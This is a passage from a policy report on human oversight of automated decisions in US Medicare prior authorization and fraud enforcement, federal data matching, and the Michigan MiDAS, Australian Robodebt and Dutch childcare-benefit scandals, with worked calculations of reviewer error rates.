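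PYMNTS's wording supports both readings, because "first submission" suggests a second one, while "after physician review" suggests that a physician hadn't yet seen the request. The 84% therefore can't be used to calculate an override rate. To settle the question, Cohere would have to report how many first submissions its software didn't approve, and how many of those a clinician approved using the same documents.

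Cohere has also told the Texas Medical Association that its online process is quick, West reported in *WISeR Online Prior Auth Process for Original Medicare Shows Promise*. This is the company's own assessment, though the association passed it on to Texas doctors.

### Fewer procedures

The trial seems to have reduced treatment. In October 2026, Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett published a study in *JAMA* comparing the six trial states with others over the trial's first six months. Levin-Scherz (2026) summarises the results in *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care*. Relative to other states, the use of steroid injections fell by about 15% and that of other targeted treatments by about 20%. The use of treatments outside the trial didn't change significantly, so a general decline in medical care is an unlikely explanation. The data included patients who weren't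 on Medicare, so the fall among Medicare patients may have been larger.

This supports CMS's claim that prior authorization reduces the use of these treatments, but it doesn't show that the right patients went without them, since refusing requests at random would also reduce use. Some of the fall may have come from clinicians refusing unnecessary procedures, and some from doctors who stopped submitting requests or patients still waiting for an answer.

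### Whether OMB's safeguards apply

WISeR appears to serve two of the purposes that OMB's memo presumes to be high-impact: allocating care under public insurance and controlling health insurance costs. But it is unclear whether HHS lists WISeR as high-impact. HHS's 2025 inventory contained only two high-impact uses, neither yet deployed, while WISeR's reviews began in January 2026.

HHS could argue that the software isn't a principal basis for any refusal, because a clinician reviews each one. OPM's reading of the memo would support that argument if the clinicians independently examined the evidence, which nobody outside the companies can currently confirm. The argument doesn't work for approvals, which may be based on the software alone. Those approvals help the patient, but they still determine access to care and commit public money.

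The memo's exemption for pilots of limited scale and duration fits WISeR poorly. CMS describes WISeR as a six-year "model test" in its Federal Register notice, *Medicare Program; Implementation of Prior Authorization for Select Services* (2025). WISeR is due to end on 31 December 2031, and OMB doesn't say how many years count as "limited." But the trial covers traditional Medicare patients across six states, and CMS may add more states and treatments. A planning document in EFF's records discusses adding cancer treatment and air ambulances.

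The exemption also requires agencies to let people opt in or out where possible. Irene's doctor can choose when the company reviews her injection but can't ordinarily avoid the review. CMS plans to exempt doctors who submit at least 10 requests and win approval for 90% of them, but Irene has no say in whether her doctor qualifies.

Congress could end the trial before HHS has to answer any of this. In June the House Appropriations Committee approved a bill that would cut off WISeR's funding, but the bill stalled. In July the Senate voted 46–50 against taking up a resolution to repeal WISeR. The temporary spending law that keeps the trial running expires on 11 December 2026.

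## How does human review work in federal fraud detection?

In WISeR, a clinician decides whether a patient needs a treatment, while CMS's fraud investigators often have to find out whether anyone received it. They mostly investigate providers, meaning anyone who bills for care, including doctors, laboratories and companies that sell wheelchairs. If CMS finds a suspicion of fraud credible, it can immediately stop all of the provider's Medicare payments, often before the provider knows it is suspected.

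### From a flag to a suspension

Suppose Tom Keller runs a small company that delivers urinary catheters. A nearby spinal injury clinic closes its supply desk and sends him 60 new patients, which triples his Medicare billing. CMS's software compares him with similar suppliers and flags him.

CMS lets software act alone on small amounts. In the first eight months of 2025, automated checks in the payment system refused more than 800,000 items or services, according to CMS's *Crushing Fraud* (2025). They were worth about $141 million, an average of roughly $176 each. When the suspicion is about a whole company, a person reviews it. GAO reports that CMS uses data analytics to spot unusual billing patterns, which give investigators leads and inform decisions such as payment suspensions. Private insurers told GAO they do much the same.

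Most of the investigators work for private contractors. An investigator could ask Tom for delivery receipts, visit his warehouse or phone his patients, and would probably soon learn about the clinic. The contractor can recommend a suspension, but CMS decides whether to impose it after consulting HHS's Office of Inspector General (HHS-OIG).

| Step | Who decides | When the provider can respond |
|---|---|---|
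| Automatic refusal of a claim | Software, following CMS's rules | Afterwards, on appeal |
| Investigation | A contractor's investigator | If the investigator asks for records or an interview |
| Payment suspension | CMS, after consulting HHS-OIG | Usually after the payments stop, in a written rebuttal |
| Revocation of the right to bill Medicare | CMS | Afterwards, on appeal |
| Exclusion from all federal health programmes | HHS-OIG and, since 2026, CMS | Before HHS-OIG excludes someone for fraud, normally at a hearing |

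CMS's laboratory investigations give a rough idea of how often investigators act on a suspicion. CMS (2026) announced in August that it had investigated 600 laboratories and suspended payments to 185 (31%), which suggests that investigators don't simply confirm every lead. But the other 415 were not necessarily honest, since some investigations may still have been open and CMS may have dealt with others in different ways. Becker's Payer Issues' *CMS touts blocking $1.6B in potentially fraudulent Medicare payments* notes that AI was among the tools CMS used to search the claims.

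The Medicaid Fraud War Room, a federal strike force launched in April 2026, flagged 50 providers in its first 88 days, all through data analysis rather than complaints, Physicians Practice (2026) reported. All 50 received a federal notice of intent to exclude them, a state sanction or both. The published total doesn't include any providers whom the software picked out but investigators cleared, so it can't show how often the software was wrong.

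### A credible allegation

CMS doesn't have to prove fraud before it suspends payments. Medicare's regulations require a "credible allegation of fraud", which can come from any source, and they list data mining of claims as one example. An allegation is credible if it has "indicia of reliability". Read literally, this means the jump in Tom's billing could itself be the allegation. Someone still has to judge it reliable, but the definition doesn't require them to phone a patient or check a delivery receipt first.

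Medicaid's definition requires more checking. The state must verify the allegation, review the evidence carefully and judge each case individually. It then has less discretion than CMS. Foley & Lardner's *Medicare Payment Suspensions Emerge as a Key Tool in Federal Anti-Fraud Efforts* explains that if the state finds the allegation credible and an investigation is pending, it must suspend payments unless it has good cause not to. Good cause can include the risk that patients will lose access to care, which might protect Tom if nobody else delivered catheters in his area.

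A Medicare payment suspension is generally supposed to end within 18 months, according to Foley & Lardner. CMS can extend it if HHS-OIG is considering the case or the Justice Department asks in writing. The suspended provider can send a rebuttal, which CMS must consider, but can't appeal the suspension itself.

CMS can also suspend payments while it is still gathering evidence. In the first quarter of 2026, it suspended payments to more than 200 hospice and home health providers in California that it considered high-risk. CMS's *CPI Quarterly Dashboard* (2026) describes these payments as "paused while CMS investigates". A person chose to impose each pause, but a slow investigation leaves the provider unpaid for longer, and CMS loses nothing by the delay.

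### Exclusion and CMS's new power

Exclusion is a harsher penalty. Federal health programmes won't pay for anything that an excluded person provides, orders or prescribes, even if the person's employer submits the bill. Maynard Nexsen's *CMS Granted "Force Multiplier" Exclusion Power as Revocation Volumes Explode* points out that excluded people also can't serve as a healthcare company's chief executive or general counsel. The government must exclude people convicted of certain crimes, but it can choose whether to exclude on other grounds, including false claims.

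The procedure is more careful because the penalty is so severe. According to HHS-OIG's *Exclusions FAQs*, the office usually sends a notice of intent, allows 30 days for a written reply and considers all the evidence before deciding. If it proposes to exclude Tom for false claims, he has 60 days to request a hearing before an administrative law judge. If he does, the exclusion normally can't take effect until the judge upholds it, unless patients' health or safety requires immediate action. He could then appeal to a board within HHS and eventually to a federal court.

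A payment suspension could also put Tom out of business, but he gets no hearing before it starts. The usual justification is that a suspension is temporary and the government may later release the money. That argument is much less persuasive for a small company that can't survive several months without income.

HHS-OIG says it has imposed exclusions since about 1981. According to a Federal Register notice, the power belongs to the HHS secretary, who has delegated it to HHS-OIG. In July 2026 Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. announced that CMS would share the power. The inspector general, March Bell, called the change a "force multiplier". McDermott's *CMS enforcement arsenal expands to share OIG's exclusion authority* (2026) found that by 12 August HHS had published no formal delegation and hadn't said whether CMS would follow the same steps as HHS-OIG. Epstein Becker Green's *Exclusion Authority*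 raised similar doubts about the limits of the power and the procedure for using it.

The delegation followed in October, according to *CMS gains new authority to exclude providers from Medicare, Medicaid* (Kuchno, 2026). A week later, *CMS' Authority To Kick Providers Out Of Medicare And Medicaid* (KFF Health News, 2026), summarising a Modern Healthcare story, warned that CMS had not clearly explained how providers could challenge its decisions. HHS-OIG updated its answers to questions about the arrangement on 27 October. Its *What's New* (2026) refers to a joint delegation of "certain" exclusion authority, so CMS apparently doesn't have all of HHS-OIG's powers.

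When only HHS-OIG could exclude providers, CMS had to persuade a separate organisation to exclude a provider that CMS suspected. If CMS can now investigate and exclude a provider without HHS-OIG's agreement, that check is gone, and the appeal judge may be the first person outside CMS to look at the evidence.

### Four times as many suspensions

A CMS official said the agency hopes to quadruple provider suspensions over the next six months (Robles, 15 October 2026). CMS suspended Medicare payments to 537 providers in 2025, according to Epstein Becker Green, or about 270 every six months. Quadrupling that rate would mean about 1,070 suspensions in six months, or eight or nine every working day. The target may be higher, because CMS was already suspending providers faster in 2026 than in 2025.

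Somebody has to review the evidence for each suspension, even if the increase is due to CMS getting better at finding fraud. If a proper investigation takes 40 hours, the additional 800 suspensions would need about 35 more full-time investigators for six months. If only a third of investigations led to a suspension, as with the laboratories, CMS would need about 105. Without the extra staff, it could reach its target only by spending less time on each case or by suspending a larger share of the providers it investigates. A numerical target also gives officials a reason to decide doubtful cases against the provider.

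CMS is also revoking billing rights more often. It revoked those of 1,413 providers and suppliers in the first quarter of 2026, which Maynard Nexsen describes as a 40% increase from previous years. At that pace, the year's total would be about 5,650, only slightly more than the 5,586 that Epstein Becker Green gives for 2025, so most of the increase seems to have happened before 2026.

The legal grounds for revocation are also growing. A November rule lets CMS revoke a provider's Medicare certification if its parent company broke federal rules (LaPointe, 2026, *New CMS rule ties Medicare billing privileges to owner conduct*). Later that month, CMS proposed another rule that would make it easier to refuse or revoke enrolment when it suspects fraud (Vaidya, 2026, *CMS proposes sweeping reforms to curb healthcare fraud*).

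### 58,500 flags

Suppose a programme receives 1,000,000 claims and 1% of them are fraudulent. The software catches 90% of the 10,000 frauds and wrongly flags 5% of the 990,000 honest claims. The rates are the same as in Dana's agency, but the volume is ten times as large.

| | Claims | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 10,000 | 9,000 |
| Honest | 990,000 | 49,500 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 58,500 |

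Only 9,000 of the 58,500 flags, or about 15%, are correct. Reviewing all the flags at 20 minutes each takes 19,500 hours. If that many arrive every month and each reviewer works 140 hours a month, the programme needs about 139 reviewers. At two minutes per flag, the work takes 1,950 hours and needs only 14 reviewers.

The quicker option saves 17,550 hours but leaves reviewers too little time to phone an employer or request a record. If they can only look at the score again, they have no good way to tell the 49,500 honest claims from the 9,000 frauds. They could confirm everything, which would punish the honest claimants, or dismiss nearly everything, which would be right about 85% of the time but miss nearly all of the fraud.

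A programme can reduce reviewers' work by adding another test before a person sees the file. Suppose it checks each flagged claim against separate evidence, such as delivery records, and this check is as accurate as the first. It would confirm 8,100 of the frauds, miss another 900, and wrongly confirm 2,475 honest claims as fraudulent. Reviewers would then receive 10,575 files, 77% of them fraudulent. At 20 minutes each, reviewing them would take 3,525 hours. The method works this well only if the two checks make unrelated mistakes. A second model trained on the same billing data would probably flag the same honest people.

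Fraudsters also change their methods, so the 90% catch rate may not last. *AI 'is changing the game' in fraud threats and prevention efforts* (Graham, 2026) reports that Chad Bungard of the Social Security Administration's inspector general's office warned in September that "the criminals are looking towards AI to commit fraud". To notice a decline, an agency would also have to investigate a random sample of unflagged claims, and it would spend most of that time on honest people.

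### How examiners use a risk score

People who examine possible fraud can misjudge an AI model's results. Gavin Ugale runs the Program Integrity Alliance, a non-partisan non-profit that works on the integrity of public spending. In *Bias in the Loop*, Ugale (2026) distinguishes flaws in a model from the ways people interpret its results. Examiners may rely too heavily on a risk score and may be drawn to the kinds of fraud they already know. Ugale regards these tendencies as predictable results of making decisions under pressure, not as personal failings.

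GAO describes a scheme in which 15 providers allegedly billed Medicare for more than $4 billion in catheters they never supplied. An examiner who worked on that case might later see a catheter company with a high score and a sudden jump in billing, and not look for an innocent explanation. The same examiner might spend too little time on an unfamiliar scheme with a moderate score.

Over time the two habits could reinforce each other. If examiners confirm mostly familiar kinds of fraud, and the agency uses the confirmed cases to train its next model, the model will learn to give those kinds higher scores. The examiners' success rate would then appear to rise, even if the agency were missing more of the other kinds of fraud.

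Ugale wants agencies to treat how people use these tools as a design problem, and to test it in pilots and audits as well as the model's accuracy. For example, an agency could hide the score until the examiner has written down a first opinion, or require at least one innocent explanation for every suspicious pattern. It could also give two examiners the same file with different scores. If their decisions followed the scores, the agency would know the examiners were adding little.

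CMS estimates that its actions against providers prevented $11.9 billion in potentially fraudulent Medicare payments from fiscal year 2022 to 2024. Even if the estimate is generous, the sum is large enough to support using analytics to find leads. But GAO's published results for CMS don't show how many of the providers were honest or how often investigators rejected a lead. Without those numbers, it is hard to assess GAO's January 2026 advice to keep a human in the loop. OMB's memo presumes that fraud detection is high-impact, but HHS's 2025 inventory listed no deployed system in that category.

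### Matching records at the Treasury

The Treasury's Do Not Pay service checks people and companies due to receive federal money against databases such as death records. It usually looks for a specific fact, such as a death, instead of calculating how suspicious someone seems. The agency that runs the payment programme then has to check any match and decide whether to pay.

In fiscal year 2026 the Treasury used this service to screen more than 2.3 billion records, up from 641 million a year earlier, and the share of federal programmes with access to it rose from 4% to 99%, according to *Treasury Expands Do Not Pay to 99% of Federal Programs* (2026). The Treasury added nine data sources, including company registrations and some information from the master file of Social Security numbers. The expansion carried out a March 2025 executive order on fraud and waste. The Treasury also reported the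 return of $175 million paid to people who had died.

A match is easier to check than a fraud score because the reviewer knows exactly which fact is in question. If a database wrongly lists someone as dead, one conversation should settle it. But the volume makes review difficult. If only one in 10,000 of those 2.3 billion checks produced a false match, agencies would have 230,000 mistakes to find, some involving people who need the payment to cover their rent.

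### Verification and notice under the Privacy Act

Congress anticipated this problem in 1988, when it added rules on computer matching to the Privacy Act. Under 5 U.S.C. 552a(p), an agency can't suspend, reduce, end or finally deny someone's federal benefits because of a computer match until it has done three things:

- It has independently verified the information.
- It has sent the person its findings and explained how to contest them.
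- It has waited until the person's time to respond has run out, which is 30 days if the programme has no period of its own.

The law defines verification unusually well. The agency must investigate and confirm the specific information it is relying on. For income, this includes the amount, whether the person actually had access to it, and when. If Dana's wage records came from another agency or an outside source, her reviewer would have to establish whether she had earned $2,200. A good way to do that would be to call the warehouse's payroll office rather than reread her score. Skipping verification was central to the failures of Michigan's MiDAS and Australia's Robodebt.

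The law doesn't explicitly require a person to do the verifying, so an agency might argue that checking another database is enough. But the word "independently" should rule out using a database that copied the warehouse's original error, because the second check would confirm the mistake.

The rule has exceptions. An agency's Data Integrity Board, the internal committee that oversees matching, can waive verification if the information is limited to a person's identity and the benefits another agency paid, and the board is highly confident that the information is accurate. The person must still receive notice. An agency can also act before the notice period ends if waiting could threaten public health or safety.

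Other exceptions exempt a match from the rule entirely. One covers matches by law enforcement agencies to gather evidence against a named person in an existing investigation. In 2010 Congress exempted matches that HHS or its inspector general performs to look for fraud, waste and abuse. In 2016 it exempted matches by inspectors general in their audits and investigations, including those that another agency performs in coordination with them. The rule therefore probably doesn't protect Tom, whose case belongs to HHS, although it could protect Dana. But an agency could exempt Dana's match by arranging it with its inspector general.

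Presidential orders in 2025 and 2026 pushed agencies to share more data. A March 2025 order directed them to remove "information silos" as far as the law allowed. An executive order can't repeal a statute, and section 552a(p), which requires agencies to verify matches before cutting anyone's benefits, appears to remain in force. Agencies that match more records under these orders must therefore verify more matches, even if they lack the staff.

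Dana is also in a stronger position than she was under OMB's memo, because the Privacy Act lets people sue. To sue, she would have to be a citizen or permanent resident, and she could win damages only by proving that the agency broke the law intentionally or wilfully. She would also need to know that a match had happened, but the required notice should tell her what the agency had found.

### Acting before the money is gone

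The argument for speed is that stolen money is very hard to recover. The alternative, which the government calls "pay and chase", is to pay every claim and then pursue the fraudsters. Federal News Network's *CMS, Education tout data-driven fraud prevention savings* (2026) describes how CMS and the Education Department are both promoting prevention instead.

In a Florida case reported by CMS (2026), a supplier billed Medicare $6.1 million for catheters for 500 people on 15 December 2025 and $12.3 million for another 777 people the next day. CMS suspended the payments before any of this money reached the supplier. If investigators had needed to prove fraud in court first, the owners could have taken the $18.4 million and disappeared.

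But Medicare can sometimes prevent a loss without skipping human review. In another case, a Texas company billed about $5.5 million for orthotics, such as braces. Investigators interviewed six of the patients, who had never heard of the company and didn't need the products. At 20 minutes each, six interviews would take two hours, and Medicare ordinarily holds an electronic claim for about two weeks before paying it. Calling Tom's patients would probably have cleared him, because they would have confirmed that their catheters had arrived.

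Suppose CMS suspends Tom without making them. His company spends $180,000 a month and takes in $200,000, of which $120,000 comes from Medicare, so he now loses $100,000 a month. His savings of $250,000 would last about ten weeks, but a suspension can last 18 months. His patients would have to find another supplier quickly, because many people with spinal injuries need catheters several times a day. If CMS cleared Tom after six months, it could release the money it had held, but his company might have closed by then.

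A wrongful revocation can do even more damage. Morgan Lewis' *CMS announces sweeping anti healthcare fraud initiatives* (2026) warns that state Medicaid programmes and private insurers often follow Medicare's lead, so a provider may lose nearly all of its income. The law firm argues that early action based on undisclosed data and AI tools has already harmed honest providers. It has an interest in arguing this because it represents providers, but wrongful revocations do happen. In April 2026 an HHS judge found no basis for a revocation that had stopped a provider from billing Medicare for about 16 months, since December 2024.

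An agency can also reduce the harm from a false flag. The Education Department screens applicants for student aid in real time and asks those it considers high-risk to show government identification. The department says this check blocked nearly $200 million in fraud in two months, according to *Trump admin requiring gov issued ID to apply for federal student aid* (Nelson, 2026). An honest student with a passport can clear up the mistake without waiting for an investigation. But a student without identification may give up, and the department could then count that student's aid as blocked fraud.

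The department had to reprocess some aid applications because of a problem with its fraud evaluation, according to *ED Reprocesses FAFSA Transactions Due to Fraud Evaluation Issue* from NASFAA, which represents financial aid administrators. Identity checks also can't catch every scheme. In October the Treasury identified $270 million in suspicious activity linked to possible student aid fraud, including "ghost students" who enrol only to collect the money. *Treasury identifies $270 million in suspicious activity* (Mack, 2026) reports that the Treasury referred the findings to federal investigators, who still have to establish how much of the activity was fraudulent.

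## What went wrong in benefit systems that accused people with little human review?

Michigan's unemployment agency, Australia's welfare department and the Dutch tax authority each used software to decide which people to pursue for repayment of benefits they supposedly weren't owed. Courts and official inquiries later examined what staff at each agency had checked. Staff were often involved, but many couldn't change the result or didn't try to.

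### An unanswered questionnaire in Michigan

Michigan began using MiDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, in October 2013. The system compared what claimants had told the Unemployment Insurance Agency with employers' records. When the two didn't match, it sent the claimant a questionnaire, which had to be answered within 10 days online or 14 days by post.

According to the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order Denying Motions by FAST Enterprises LLC*, MiDAS treated a missing reply as proof of deliberate fraud. It treated some multiple-choice answers the same way, even if the claimant also said the mistake was unintentional. Fraud depends on intent, which MiDAS had no means of assessing. The system then issued demands for the overpayment plus a penalty of up to four times that amount, and the agency took tax refunds and wages from people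 who didn't pay.

Patti Jo Cahoo stopped collecting benefits in June 2013. In May 2014 an examiner opened a fraud case, and MiDAS posted a questionnaire to an online account that she no longer had much reason to check. A year later, because she hadn't replied, the agency charged her $34,475, including a $28,380 penalty. She admitted deleting some of the agency's emails.

Staff could also make fraud findings, but they applied the same "logic trees", the agency's written rules for each type of case. In Michelle Davison's case, employees' names appear beside all but one of the recorded steps. The agency had sent her questionnaire to an address where she said she no longer lived, and a later notice came back as undeliverable. She gave the agency a new address in December 2014, but it never resent the questionnaire, and in January it issued a fraud finding against her. She won a late appeal in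 2017.

### Error rates with and without an investigator

After pressure from Congress and a lawsuit, Michigan reviewed every unappealed unemployment fraud finding from October 2013 to August 2015. *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (Michigan Talent Investment Agency, 2017) reports the results.

| How the agency reached the finding | Findings reviewed | Share reversed | Approximate number reversed |
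|---|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% | 34,200 |
| Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% | 9,900 |

The better-known figure of 93% comes from an earlier, partial review, in which the state reversed 20,965 of 22,427 findings (Michigan Building Trades, 2017).

In most of the reversed cases, claimants had received money they weren't entitled to but hadn't intended to defraud anyone, so these reversals don't mean that 85% of the people owed nothing. A fraud finding could still greatly increase what they owed. Someone overpaid by $1,000 would owe $1,000 for a mistake and up to $5,000 for fraud.

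Findings handled by an investigator were about half as likely to be reversed as those the computer made alone. This doesn't show how much human review helped, because the agency didn't assign cases to investigators at random and the published results don't explain how it chose them. If investigators mostly received cases in which the claimant had replied, they had more information than the computer did. If they received the most confusing cases, they may have done better than their 44% reversal rate suggests.

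The review also counted only findings of fraud, so it left out anyone an investigator had cleared. Suppose 85 of every 100 flags were wrong in both groups. If investigators confirmed all 15 real frauds and 44% of their fraud findings were wrong, they must have cleared about 73 of the 85 innocent people, which would be excellent work. But if only 44% of the cases they received were wrong to begin with, they could have confirmed every case and produced the same error rate.

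It is also unclear how much the investigators did. A few months earlier, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency (2017) had described such cases as having "some level of staff involvement", which could mean very little. An employee opened three fraud cases against another claimant, Kristen Mendyk, but according to the log, the software then moved each one from pending to closed within seconds, between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m. An agency witness still said that an examiner had made the decisions. The state's reviewers may also have been more reluctant to overturn a colleague's decision than a computer's.

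The figures therefore can't show how much human review helped, but it was far from adequate, since the state reversed nearly half of the findings that had supposedly involved some human review.

### How Michigan tried to put it right

The agency turned off automatic fraud findings in August 2015, after staff warned the director that the system was finding fraud too often. The next month, the US Labor Department told it that a fraud determination "may not be made by an automated system", according to the court's later *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment*.

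The state's review covered 49,910 people and led to more than $20.8 million in refunds. The Michigan Supreme Court then ruled, in *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), that people could sue the state for damages if it had taken their property without due process. Bridge Michigan reported that more than 3,000 people would share a $20 million settlement, which a judge approved in January 2024. They would get less than $6,700 each on average, before any legal fees. The agency's supervisors didn't have to pay anything, because a federal appeals court found that they hadn't broken any clearly established law, according to Justia's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023).

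Michigan also banned fraud findings based "solely" on discrepancies that a computer identified. The word "solely" has the same weakness here as in European data protection law. The finding against Davison might have passed this test because employees' names appeared at almost every step.

In November 2026 the agency replaced its computer system with MiUI. *Michigan rolls out new unemployment system* (Briscoe, 2026) reports that officials want to automate routine work so that staff can give complicated claims more individual attention. This division of work is sensible if the agency treats fraud accusations as complicated.

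### How averaging created debts in Australia

Robodebt, which ran from 2015 to November 2019, was the Australian government's scheme for recovering supposed overpayments of welfare benefits. These benefits depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the tax office's figures covered a whole year. The Department of Human Services often spread the annual figure evenly across fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported.

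Suppose Mia Tran earns $2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year and claims no benefits. She then loses her job and earns nothing for the other 13 fortnights. In this simplified example, the benefit is $600 a fortnight, reduced by 50 cents for every dollar of earnings above $200. Mia reports her earnings correctly and receives the full $600 each fortnight while she is out of work.

Her annual income is $26,000, which averages $1,000 a fortnight.

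| Per fortnight | Fortnights 1–13, working | Fortnights 14–26, unemployed |
|---|---|---|
| Real earnings | $2,000 | $0 |
| Averaged earnings | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Benefit Mia received | $0 | $600 |
| Benefit due on averaged earnings | None claimed | $200 |
| False overpayment | $0 | $400 |

Over 13 fortnights, the false overpayment comes to $5,200. The tax office's figure, Mia's reports and the division are all correct, so checking the calculation would not reveal the error. To find it, a reviewer would have to see Mia's payslips or ask her employer when she had worked.

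Averaging can give the right answer for someone with steady earnings. But Peter Whiteford, who analysed the method for the royal commission that investigated Robodebt, pointed out in Austaxpolicy that many people on benefits don't work standard full-time hours. Students are especially likely to have uneven earnings, because the academic year and the tax year don't match.

MiDAS used a similar method but averaged income over a shorter period. According to an earlier opinion of the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, it spread a claimant's income for a quarter evenly across every week, even if the claimant had truthfully reported earning nothing in some of them. In 2015 the agency found that one claimant, Khadija Cole, had earned exactly $733.45 in each of 13 consecutive weeks, and charged her $24,530.

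In Australia, the government raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, Mortgage Business reported. It collected more than A$750 million from 381,000 of them, according to The New Daily (2023). The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme found that averaging, as the government used it, was inaccurate and unlawful. An error rate like Michigan's matters less here because a debt based only on averaging had no legal basis, even if the amount was correct.

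The Australian government agreed to a A$1.2 billion settlement over its Robodebt scheme in 2020, and a court approved another settlement in June 2026. By then the scheme had cost the government more than A$2.4 billion, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). That is over three times what the government had wrongly collected.

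### Dutch parents after the risk score

At the Dutch tax authority, which also pays childcare benefits, a risk model selected parents and a civil servant then carried out additional checks. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights analyzed applications from 2014 and 2018 and found that parents of foreign descent were up to twice as likely to be selected for checks or enforcement (NL Times, *Ethnically diverse parents targeted far more often*, 2022). The tax authority also admitted that it had checked 11,000 people more strictly because they had a second nationality (DutchNews.nl, 2020).

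The unfair selection might have done limited harm if officials had then cleared the honest parents, but they wrongly ordered many of them to repay thousands of euros. The tax authority long held that parents who couldn't prove they had paid their full share of the childcare costs could lose the whole year's benefit. Even if an official checked the receipts correctly, a parent who had received €10,000 and couldn't account for €300 might have to repay the full €10,000, which could ruin the family.

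A parliamentary committee concluded in 2020 that the authority had cared so much about efficiency and preventing fraud that it gave little or no consideration to individual situations (NL Times, 2020). The committee also blamed ministers, parliament and judges. Appealing to a court therefore did not guarantee that someone would take a fresh look at the case.

The number of victims is still uncertain. A second parliamentary inquiry found that officials had wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud, according to DutchNews.nl's *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024). But NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026) reports that the finance ministry paid compensation to at least 20,000 people who weren't victims. At €30,000 each, that would be about €600 million. Neither inquiry's headline findings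 include an error rate for the risk model that could be compared with Michigan's.

The Dutch government resigned over the affair in January 2021. The privacy regulator later fined the tax authority €2.75 million and the finance ministry €3.7 million, according to DutchNews.nl (2022).

### What a reviewer could have fixed

A person looking at the file could have caught some of Michigan's mistakes. The agency took $5,983.71 from Mendyk's wages and tax refunds between 2014 and 2016, while several of its letters to her came back undelivered. She acknowledged misreporting her wages but said it was an accident. Anyone who noticed the returned mail would have had good reason to doubt that she was admitting guilt by not replying.

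To correct other mistakes, employees needed more information or more authority. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* reports that MiDAS often accused people based on incomplete information because of a fault in importing data. An employee who saw only the same data would have been no better able to decide. The head of the unit that collected overpayments spoke to claimants by phone but had no power to stop collection. When claimants disputed the fraud finding, her staff told them to hang up and call customer service.

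A consultant had advised the agency to have an examiner review the software's recommendations. That would have been an improvement, but examiners would have needed a manager's approval to disagree with the software, making it easier to accuse someone than to clear them. The consultant also wanted to change a culture in which staff were "reluctant to render a fraud determination", which would have had the same effect.

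All three governments also made the accused person do much of the work to disprove the accusation. Robodebt's debts went back to the 2010–11 financial year, so someone who received a demand in 2016 might have needed payslips from a job they had left five years earlier. A reviewer in such a system often sees an accusation without a defence, and may reasonably think the accusation is the only evidence. In Michigan, Grant Bauserman protested in time against a demand for $19,910, but the agency still took his tax refund before reviewing what he had sent. It later declared its finding void and returned the money. The US Privacy Act's matching rule instead makes the agency do the verification.

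No reviewer of individual cases could have fixed Robodebt's legal problem. Officials raised the possible need for new legislation in January and February 2015, before the scheme began, according to the Law Society Journal. Tribunal members later rejected averaging in many individual cases, yet the scheme continued until 2019, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. A reviewer who cancelled Mia's $5,200 debt would not have helped the next person whose income the department averaged, so somebody with authority over the rule had to withdraw it. Michigan had a similar problem on a smaller scale. A lawyer who ran the agency's policy unit testified that he had advised against its fraud rules and that the director hadn't listened.

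OMB's safeguards for high-impact AI probably wouldn't have applied to MiDAS or to Robodebt's averaging, even if a US federal agency had run them, because both followed rules that people wrote. The safeguards could have covered the Dutch risk model if it had learned its scoring from past cases.

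## How well do people catch the mistakes of automated systems?

The cases in Michigan, Australia and the Netherlands are a biased sample of human review, because nobody holds an inquiry when a reviewer corrects a mistake. To find out how well reviewers usually catch mistakes, researchers need experiments, or records of decisions for which someone later worked out the right answer. Green drew on much of this research in his survey of 41 policies, and concluded that governments should stop relying on human oversight to protect people from bad algorithms.

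His argument has four steps:

1. Policies on government algorithms assume that people can spot and correct the software's mistakes.
2. Research shows that people usually can't do this reliably.
3. The policies therefore make flawed software look safe enough to use.
4. When the software harms someone, front-line employees get the blame, although officials and vendors chose and designed the system.

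### What the policies assume

Fourteen of the 41 documents Green reviewed rely on staff using their discretion. In one, officials in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which uses a tool to score reports of child abuse and neglect, expected "few, if any, unintended adverse effects" because workers were willing to use their own judgment. The company behind COMPAS, which predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, acknowledged that the tool makes mistakes and told staff to override it as appropriate.

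However, ten of the 41 documents concern US risk assessment tools that Green picked because they were controversial, so the sample may overstate how common the assumption is. Some policymakers also knew about the problem. When official guidance cites research on how people use algorithms, it usually expresses doubts, especially about over-reliance. A lawmaker who expects reviewers to miss most mistakes could still want a person to hear the claimant's side. The argument is strongest against policies that promise to catch errors, such as the White House's 2024 statement that people would verify AI-assisted diagnoses.

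### When a reviewer makes things better

The second step is harder to test, because a reviewer can catch many mistakes and still make the results worse. Take a yes-or-no decision that the system gets wrong in a share *e* of cases. The reviewer corrects a share *c* of the wrong outputs, and wrongly overturns a share *w* of the correct ones. The error rate after review is:

*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*w*

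Here *e*(1 − *c*) is the rate of mistakes the reviewer misses, and (1 − *e*)*w* is the rate of new mistakes the reviewer adds. Review reduces errors only if the reviewer corrects more mistakes than they add, which means *ec* must be greater than (1 − *e*)*w*.

Suppose a system handles 1,000 cases and gets 10% of them wrong. The reviewer corrects 40% of the 100 mistakes, which leaves 60. The reviewer also wrongly overturns 5% of the 900 correct outputs, which adds 45. The total is 105 mistakes, five more than without the reviewer.

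At this error rate, a reviewer has to be nine times as likely to change a wrong output as a correct one to fix as many errors as they introduce, and this reviewer is only eight times as likely. The table shows the same reviewer working with better and worse systems.

| System's error rate | Mistakes per 1,000 before review | Mistakes after review | Ratio of *c* to *w* needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
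| 1% | 10 | 56 | 99 |
| 5% | 50 | 78 | 19 |
| 10% | 100 | 105 | 9 |
| 20% | 200 | 160 | 4 |
| 50% | 500 | 325 | 1 |

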